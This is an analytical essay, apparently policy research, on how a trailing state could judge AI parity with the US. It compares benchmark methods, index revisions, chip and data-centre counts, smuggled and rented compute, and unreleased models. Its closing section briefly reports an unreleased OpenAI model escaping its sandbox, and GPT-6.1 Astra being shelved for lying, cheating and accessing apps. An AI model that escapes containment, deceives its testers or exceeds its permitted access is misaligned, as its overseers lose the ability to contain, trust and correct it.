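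The figure of 2.7 per cent comes from dividing 39 by 1,464. This percentage is meaningless because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every model's rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the scores would be 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4 per cent. If Arena added 10,000 instead, the lead would be about 0.3 per cent.

The difference in points shows that Chinese models have improved a great deal relative to American ones. In May 2023, according to Rogelberg, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a 300-point difference, the higher-rated model wins about 85 per cent of the time.

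China had been closer in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1, at 1,400 points, trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). That gap is about six points, which gives o1 a win rate of just under 51 per cent. The American lead on Arena therefore grew from about six points to 39 in the 13 months before Stanford described the gap as "effectively closed". A government that judged parity by Arena scores would have had a better case for declaring it in early 2025 than in March 2026.

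Arena is also a poor guide to strategic effect. Its voters ask their own questions and pick the answer they like. When both models can answer a question well, the vote may depend on tone or layout. A model that wins half of such votes could still be much worse than the other model at finding software flaws or running a long experiment.

Bloomberg's percentages may have a sounder basis, but their trend is clearer than what they measure. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. If the figures compare average test scores, they at least have a true zero, because a model that solves no problems scores zero, but they would still depend on how hard the tests were.

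### Item response theory

CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, to account for differences in difficulty between benchmark tasks. A student who gets 60 per cent on a hard paper may be more able than one who gets 80 per cent on an easy paper, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

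Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100 per cent as θ rises above δ, and zero as θ falls below it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks.

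The formula gives a model's odds on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, as e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). Under this formula, a single number, θ₁ − θ₂, describes the gap between two AI models on every task.

CAISI converts θ to a scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds (3^2.3). Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio lies roughly between 10 and 16. The factor of three is rounded. In July CAISI described the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would give a ratio of about 14.

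The same ratio can produce very different gaps in percentage points:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance at 12.5 times the odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 95% | 99.6% | under 5 points |

A benchmark that two models have both nearly mastered is a poor measure of the gap between them. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test against 100 for GPT-5.5, and the two tied at 96 on another. But on a set of hard cybersecurity challenges, V4 Pro scored 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.

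Even those cybersecurity scores give an odds ratio of only about five when it is calculated from the totals. A benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, and these bring the two averages closer together. The estimate of 12.5 is for a single task, so it can be higher than the ratio between overall scores even if both figures are correct.

The method's weakness is that it treats capability as a single quantity. Under the formula, a model with a higher θ than another is more likely to solve every task. Real models have uneven skills, so θ depends on which skills the tester includes and how much weight each gets. In May CAISI gave equal weight to five areas, including abstract reasoning. Its only current test of abstract reasoning was ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

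Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered four areas and left out abstract reasoning. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model that OpenAI had released in December. By this measure, the Chinese lag had fallen from about eight months to about six. Some of that fall surely reflected progress by Z.ai, but dropping the abstract reasoning test, on which Chinese models did badly, may also have contributed.

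Epoch's index has similar limits. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so percentages are as meaningless there as on Arena. A model's score can also change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in one edition of the data and 146.5 in Epoch's later edition. That difference is about a quarter of the eight-point gap that Epoch found between the best open-weight and closed models from January 2026.

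The margins of error are wider still. Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166. Because these ranges overlap, two honest analysts could disagree by several points about how far behind Kimi was, whereas two analysts counting missile silos would differ mainly over the unfinished ones. The overlap does not mean that Kimi might really be ahead, since much of the uncertainty may affect both models alike.

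### The October revision

In September 2026 the best open-weight models seemed to have almost caught up with the leading closed model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said that open models had "caught up on capability and price", because the best of them was only three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Mozilla is committed to open software, but it reported the score correctly.

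In the October edition, the gap was 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 46, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, 26 points behind Claude. The change from earlier editions came from Artificial Analysis changing the tests, not from any Chinese model becoming worse.

Artificial Analysis removed three tests from its index, added two and revised three more. The first new test, FrontierCode 2.0, measures whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept the model's changes. The second, Terminal-Bench-Science, tests models on scientific research tasks that they must carry out step by step on a computer. Artificial Analysis also raised to 60 per cent the share of the index that comes from private test sets or withheld answers, so that developers could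 not train their models on most of the material.

Forecasts had been based on the older figures. In *Prediction* in June, Dborin extended the narrowing trend between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka published his estimate of 93 days. Dborin had also found that the lag on 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months, which should have been a warning that the narrowing was specific to one index.

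### Leaked tests or changed tasks

The gap could have widened because the old tests had leaked. Benchmark questions and answers circulate online, and a model that has trained on them can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Developers can also tune a model for a well-known test without seeing the answers. If Chinese developers do more of this than American ones, public tests will understate the gap, and private tests will correct the error.

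The broadest evidence for this comes from Ihle and colleagues. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Across about 110 such measurements, the current lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

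The comparison isn't clean, because private benchmarks also test different skills. All three of the benchmarks that the study classed as reasoning were private, so leaks and a real weakness in reasoning would look the same. People who run private tests on Chinese models also often use outside hosting companies, to keep the questions away from the developer, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. And some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to material from one of them, which might have made American models look better than they were. (An American model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the initial decisions about which data points to keep.)

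CAISI's software tests show how much the measured gap between models can depend on the benchmark. SWE-Bench Verified is a public benchmark in which models fix reported bugs, while PortBench is a private one in which they rewrite programs in another language.

| | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |

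GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about 5 times on the private one, so high scores on an easy test don't fully explain the difference. Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, which weakens the case that leaks explain GPT-5.5's larger lead on the private test. Either GPT-5.5 is unusually good at translating programs, or Opus 4.8 benefited from the public test as much as GLM-5.2 did, and neither explanation requires GLM-5.2's Chinese developer, Z.ai, to have done anything special.

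Artificial Analysis's revision of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, also counts against leaks as the whole explanation. The company removed the questions it had already published and those that had become too easy. Scores fell by only two points on average, and half the models lost about half a point or less, so leaked answers had apparently done little to raise any model's score on that test.

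The gap could also have widened because the new tasks are harder or of a different kind. Artificial Analysis used to score models on all 70 research-level physics questions in a set called CritPt, but it now scores only 40, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved at every attempt. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45, a gap of 27 points. If the same two models also solved the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84 and 69 per cent on all 70, and the gap would be 15 points.

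Over several years, the measured gap between models narrows and widens in a cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides recent history into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and sets the best result in each to 100. In one early comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and the open model Llama-2 averaged 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1 on that era's benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. When nearly every model scores close to the maximum, the benchmarks leave little room for a gap. Testers then turn to harder tasks, and the leader pulls ahead again.

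Leaks and changed tasks probably both contributed to the October result. Artificial Analysis changed the privacy of its tests and the tasks in them at the same time, so its totals cannot show how much each mattered. The cause is important for judging parity. If leaks are to blame, public scores are misleading and better-protected tests would reveal the true gap. If the tasks are to blame, the best open-weight model really was three points behind on one set of tasks and 12 behind on another, and a trailing state would have to decide which set mattered.

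### Level in one skill, behind in another

In July 2026, while Kimi K3 stood near the top of the general rankings, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested its ability to attack computer systems. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But most of its credit came from partial steps, and it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that outcome in 20 of 41 cases on average.

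The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the chain in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so these results probably overstate what any of the models could do against a well-protected company. The institutes tested Kimi K3 on fewer tasks than other models, which leaves more doubt about its overall cyber ability.

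The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of such attacks. If so, a Chinese model could copy most of what standard benchmarks measure without gaining the skills a defence ministry cares about most.

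Chinese models do not trail on every benchmark. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. This was the highest score of any model in the same October index that put it 12 points behind overall. On Terminal-Bench-Science, it scored only 34 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had similarly mixed results in tests by CAISI (2025). It beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1 per cent to 91.8, but lost to it on a cybersecurity test, 40 per cent to 73.5.

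Evaluations differ on whether models lag further in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. Barry's Epoch analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used different tests and reached the opposite conclusion about GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. The cyber lag it found was longer than the four months that Epoch had found for open-weight models in general.

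Officials in 1972 could also choose whether to count launchers or warheads, but they had only a few such measures, and both sides broadly agreed on what each one counted. AI has dozens of skills, and testers disagree about how to measure each. A state that wanted parity in militarily important skills would first have to decide which skills those were, then find tests that measured them.

### Who sets the test

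CAISI is an American government body, and politicians present its results as victories. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's 2025 study of DeepSeek an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" in an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI found a growing one.

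CAISI's figures still deserve to be taken seriously. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, published its formula and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro also agrees with the eight to ten months that Ihle and colleagues found on private tests. But PortBench's secrecy, which protects it from leaks, also prevents Chinese researchers from checking whether its tasks are fair, and so makes it hard for them to trust.

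China has its own test suites, including OpenCompass from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and FlagEval from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China's lag had fallen from two or three years to "about two to three months" since DeepSeek's breakthrough. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considered Chinese models "broadly comparable" in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. His account fits the American test results fairly well, so the two countries' specialists may disagree less than the headlines suggest.

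Beijing could measure the gap with its own private test, without American approval, but it would have less access to American models than Washington has to Chinese ones. CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese open models and runs them on its own servers. For American models, it can obtain versions with some of the safeguards switched off, which is how the July study measured their full skill at cyberattacks. A Chinese tester has to send questions to an American company's servers, where the safeguards will block some of them and the company may store the rest. The results could understate American cyber skills, and China might think it had drawn level when it had not. Chinese testers also could not test models that American companies have not released.

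The joint study of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can run a test together and publish one result. But Britain and the United States are close allies, and they were testing somebody else's model. A joint American and Chinese score would need more safeguards. Each government might write half the tasks, keep them secret until the day of the test, and watch both countries' models attempt all of them on computers that neither controlled. That could settle which model solved which task, and item response theory could turn the results into a ratio of odds.

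Rival states would still have to agree on how much a point in cybersecurity should count against a point in mathematics. Britain and America managed to bargain over a similar problem in 1930, when they had to weigh a ton of heavy cruiser against a ton of light cruiser. But their ships changed little during the talks, whereas AI models and the indices that measure them change quickly. Artificial Analysis launched the fourth version of its index in January 2026 and had replaced it by the end of October. The first strategic arms talks lasted about two and a half years. In June 2024, two and a half years before December 2026, open-weight models had not yet caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo on SemiAnalysis's composite.

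## Counting chips and data centres

Compute is more like missile launchers than benchmark scores are, because it depends on physical equipment. The specialised chips that provide it cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and developers of frontier models need so many that the buildings housing them are visible in satellite photographs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues that compute is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect and measure it and very few companies can produce it.

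China is a long way behind the United States on this measure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's best models nevertheless trail by only months.

### What there is to count

Counting chips is simplest, but chips differ from one another far more than silos did. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, and Nvidia, its American rival, to produce 5.9 million. That is a lead of about four to one in chips, but about 26 to one in compute, because Nvidia's chips are much faster.

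Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 counts as about half an H100.

The H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed, so it suits training better than running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, to comply with American export rules, and Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million before sales stopped in April 2025. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but adds that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. The same chips are therefore equivalent to 224,000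 H100s for training, but arguably to at least 1.5 million for running models. Schlesinger and Kissinger had a similar argument over throw-weight and warheads.

A rival could also try to count the arithmetic operations that go into training a particular model. That number is the product of the chips' combined speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they spend on the job. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second. If Huawei gave the whole site to one model for 90 days and achieved 40 per cent of peak speed (both assumptions are invented), the total would be

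1.6 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^26 operations.

An outsider can estimate only the first of these numbers. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it spends 90 days training a model or answering customers' questions, and developers rarely disclose what hardware they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform, and Z.ai was the only notable developer whose documents recorded training on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, without saying so in its technical reports.

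### Watching Horinger from space

The Horinger site is a good test of how much a rival could learn without inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs its history from satellite photographs, company disclosures and local government announcements. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 one building was running, which the analysts inferred partly from coloured streaks on its cooling fans. (A satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a fringe.)

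In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was rising, so the analysts judged it was not yet at full capacity. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

Estimating the number of chips from the fans takes more guesswork. The analysts estimate the site's electrical power from its cooling equipment, then divide by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. This gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents as of August 2026, or about 480 per megawatt. For a building due in 2028 with a newer Huawei chip, Epoch's projections imply only about 270 per megawatt. A rival that measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong chip could therefore overestimate computing capacity by about three-quarters.

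Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of the compute of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. No plausible error would make the two equal.

A rival has time to notice a new data centre being built, because Huawei takes about two years to go from starting the shell to full operation. Compute can be added inside the building much faster. Epoch estimates that capacity at Horinger rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August.

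### National totals

Nobody has surveyed every data centre, so national estimates rely mainly on sales and trade records. Most international trade data mix AI equipment with other electronics, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), which treats its figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted known machines by location, with the warning that location does not show who uses them.

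| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | Performance of known AI supercomputers | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute delivered since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Compute that Chinese users own or rent | – | about 14% (9–24%) |

Epoch gives no margin of error for its headline shares. The margin in the last row comes from Zakaria's estimate that Chinese users have 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of a world total of about 20 million. In *A Demand-Side Analysis*, his colleague Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for its workload, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino says he relied on a good deal of guesswork, and Zakaria is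 confident only that the figure has the right order of magnitude.

Zakaria's total has four parts, and their margins differ greatly.

| How Chinese users get the compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 |
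| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 |

Legal purchases are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and AMD, the main sellers, are public companies that file accounts. Smugglers do not.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up cases from indictments and news investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts for false allegations and scales up for undetected smuggling. About half of the initial count comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each one probably sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90 per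 cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what share of smuggling is discovered. The analysts used a median estimate of 25 per cent, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. Smuggled chips are one of the larger components of China's estimated compute, so the total also depends on this assumption.

New evidence can also change the estimate abruptly. Zakaria's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro case became public. Trade records give some independent support for large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI.

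Beijing probably knows China's chip total better than Washington does. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and the government could ask its own companies how many they have. It can consult the accounts of listed companies for the American total. The trailing state has to be able to use a parity point, so compute is probably a somewhat better measure for China than the wide range of public estimates suggests.

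### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use chips without owning them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and how Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 in Japan. American law allowed such rentals, even inside the United States.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on it. Tan's account is easier to believe, since a training run can take place entirely inside the distant data centre.

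Nobody outside the industry knows how much AI compute China rents. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a range from 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on known deals, to 9 million, which is everything available to rent commercially. At the upper figure, China would be using more than half of the world's AI compute. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, but only common sense rules out the upper one, whereas a count of 5,000 Soviet silos could be ruled out on evidence.

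Rented compute also differs from silos in that the leading state may be able to take it away. In August 2026 an American agency was still mapping what Chinese companies rented, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that by early November Chinese companies were hurrying to secure more capacity abroad before Washington acted. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, to stop Chinese developers from using them remotely (*US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026)). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the rule has put at risk Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand.

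If all foreign rental ended, China's compute would fall by more than a third on Zakaria's estimate, even though no chips had moved. A cautious Chinese leader might leave rented compute out of the count because a rival's allies could cut off access to it.

### From chips to capability

Compute is an input, and developers differ in how much they get from it. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese laboratories have worked especially hard on efficiency because they are short of chips. Many of their models save computation by activating only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and others store their parameters as less precise numbers. Chan says that efficiency, along with smuggling, overseas compute and distillation, has kept Chinese laboratories close behind American ones.

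An example with invented numbers shows how efficiency can offset a shortage of chips. Suppose the leading state has 500 units of compute and the trailing state has 100, but the trailing state's developers need only a third as many operations to produce a model of the same quality. Their 100 units do the work of 300. The leader's effective advantage is then

5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7.

The leader's fivefold advantage in chips is fairly easy to see from outside, but the trailing state's threefold advantage in efficiency is not. If the efficiency advantage were actually twofold, the leader would be ahead by 2.5 to one, but if it were sixfold, the trailing state would be ahead. So a rival that knew the chip totals exactly could still be wrong about who was ahead.

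Real efficiency advantages may not last long enough to produce such a reversal. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, so American developers can use them on far more chips. Given Epoch's national shares, China would need a lasting sevenfold efficiency advantage to match the United States in effective compute.

The split between training and running models makes a national total even harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute is probably used outside the laboratories developing the most advanced models. Even the leading laboratories' shares are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google also uses its machines for other AI products and rents them to customers.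 The gap between the two figures is larger than Zakaria's entire estimate for Chinese-made chips.

Compute used to run models still matters for the balance between states. If two states had equally good models and one had seven times as many suitable chips, it could run roughly seven times as many copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models in 2025, but similarly argued that the American advantage in total compute would matter more for the economy and for security. On that view, a state could reach parity in models and remain far behind in what it could do with them.

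The H100-equivalent may be the wrong unit for that comparison. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute in ordinary H100-equivalents grew only 2.6-fold.

Most of these machines also do civilian work. A missile silo has no civilian use, so its existence is some evidence of its owner's intentions. A data centre that generates shopping recommendations could be switched to looking for flaws in a rival's software. Counting every civilian chip would exaggerate a state's military effort, but leaving them out would miss a reserve that its government could call on within days.

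### A parity point years away

Compute meets some of the five conditions for a usable count better than others. Chips can be counted individually, as missile launchers can, but their relative value depends on the task. Satellite images show data centres but not who is using them. Compute is only loosely linked to strategic effect, and the totals change very fast. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, quarterly sales would grow about tenfold during a negotiation as long as the first strategic arms talks.

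Parity depends on the ratio between the two countries' totals, which seems to change more slowly than the totals themselves. The ratio was five to one in the 2025 estimate and about seven to one in Epoch's count of October 2026. The methods differ too much for the increase to show that China fell further behind, but neither figure suggests that it is about to catch up.

Production forecasts support the same conclusion. Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the share would reach only 6 per cent at the extremes of its error margins. The main obstacle is that China cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if China smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it produced that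 year, the figure would rise to only about 11 per cent. Huawei's individual chips should also remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

These are forecasts, and the record of Cold War forecasting is a reason for caution. American policy could change the outcome much faster than Chinese factories could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so these exports would roughly double Zakaria's total for all the compute Chinese users own or rent.

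Compute can therefore show a trailing state that it has not reached parity, even when benchmarks suggest that it has. In early 2025, a Chinese leader could have concluded from Arena scores that parity had arrived, but chip counts would have shown that it had not, because the sevenfold gap was much larger than the likely errors in measuring it.

Compute can show that parity is a long way off much more reliably than it can show that parity has arrived. The top of Zakaria's range is 2.7 times the bottom, so an outside estimate like this could not distinguish a Chinese total at 80 per cent of the American one from a small Chinese lead. Beijing could narrow the range with its own records, but it would still have to decide how to weight an H20 against other chips and whether and how to adjust for efficiency.

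### Attempts to agree on a count

A treaty could in principle supply the common figures that the two governments now lack. Proposals generally combine declarations of each side's chips, inspections of large data centres, and a limit on the size of training runs or computing sites. The concentrated supply chain would help inspectors. According to Akimitsu, one company does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count many chips as they were made and then track them to their owners. This would work less well as China built its own supply chain, where outsiders would have fewer records to check.

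The governments would first need a common unit. China counts in exaflops, each a billion billion operations per second. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Chinese national network that was meant to provide more than 300 exaflops by 2025. A reader's comment on Zakaria's article cites an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents if the speech meant 8-bit operations, or about 1.6 million if it meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed. Technicians could settle that question quickly, but agreeing on how to weigh memory against arithmetic would take longer, since each side would gain from a different answer.

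Smuggled chips would cause a more serious dispute. China would have to either declare chips it had acquired in breach of American controls or leave them out and submit a total that Washington would not believe. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had a similar dispute over troop numbers for years and never resolved it.

Inspectors would also need to know what the machines were doing. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, though Tan notes that they have the technical ability. A government that opened its data centres to a rival would risk exposing its companies' methods and its own military work. Tan's objections to American controls on renting also apply here, because a developer can spread a training run across several sites or hide behind a shell company. Since efficiency keeps improving, a fixed ceiling on training operations would permit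 a more capable model each year.

Even a perfect count would not settle where to set the limit. Freezing both sides at their present totals would lock in an American lead of about seven to one. An equal ceiling would restrict the United States more than China. Under an invented limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents per site, for example, Huawei could make Horinger six times larger, while SpaceX would have to switch off more than half of Colossus 2. Ford and Brezhnev could agree on 2,400 launchers and bombers at Vladivostok because both countries were already close to that number.

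## Capabilities a rival cannot see

Chip counts and benchmark scores leave out unreleased models, which a developer uses or tests internally, or shares with selected users, but has not made public. A Chinese planner today can be fairly sure that American laboratories have better models than the ones they sell, but can't tell how much better. By contrast, Soviet planners could be fairly sure by the late 1960s that the United States had no secret field of missile silos.

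### The hidden part of the gap

The public gap is the difference between each side's best public models. Let *H* be the amount by which a side's best model of any kind exceeds its best public one. On a common scale and at one date,

true gap = public gap + *H* (leading state) − *H* (trailing state).

Suppose the best public American model leads the best public Chinese model by 8 points. If the best unreleased American model is 5 points better than the public one, and the best unreleased Chinese model is 2 points better than its public counterpart, the true gap is 8 + 5 − 2 = 11 points.

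The same calculation applies to a lag in months. Suppose a Chinese model released today matches an American one released three months ago. If the American company held its model for four months before releasing it, the company has had that capability for seven months. If the Chinese developer held its own model for one month, the true lag is six months (3 + 4 − 1).

Beijing can estimate the public gap from imperfect test results and can ask Chinese companies what they are holding back, but it does not know the American *H*. When the public gap is zero, China has drawn level only if it is holding back at least as much as the United States.

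### What American developers held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release, though outsiders such as Microsoft and the British AI Security Institute tested it. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. The same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

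GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A model that deceives its testers is a poor product, but a government might still want its capabilities, so GPT-6.1 Astra belongs in *H*.

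In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company too had delayed training. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage, for its next model by at least six weeks. Delaying training slows the leader down, whereas delaying a release only hides how far it has got. Chinese analysts cannot tell the two apart for months, because no new model appears in either case, and they have only Amodei's word that Anthropic delayed training.

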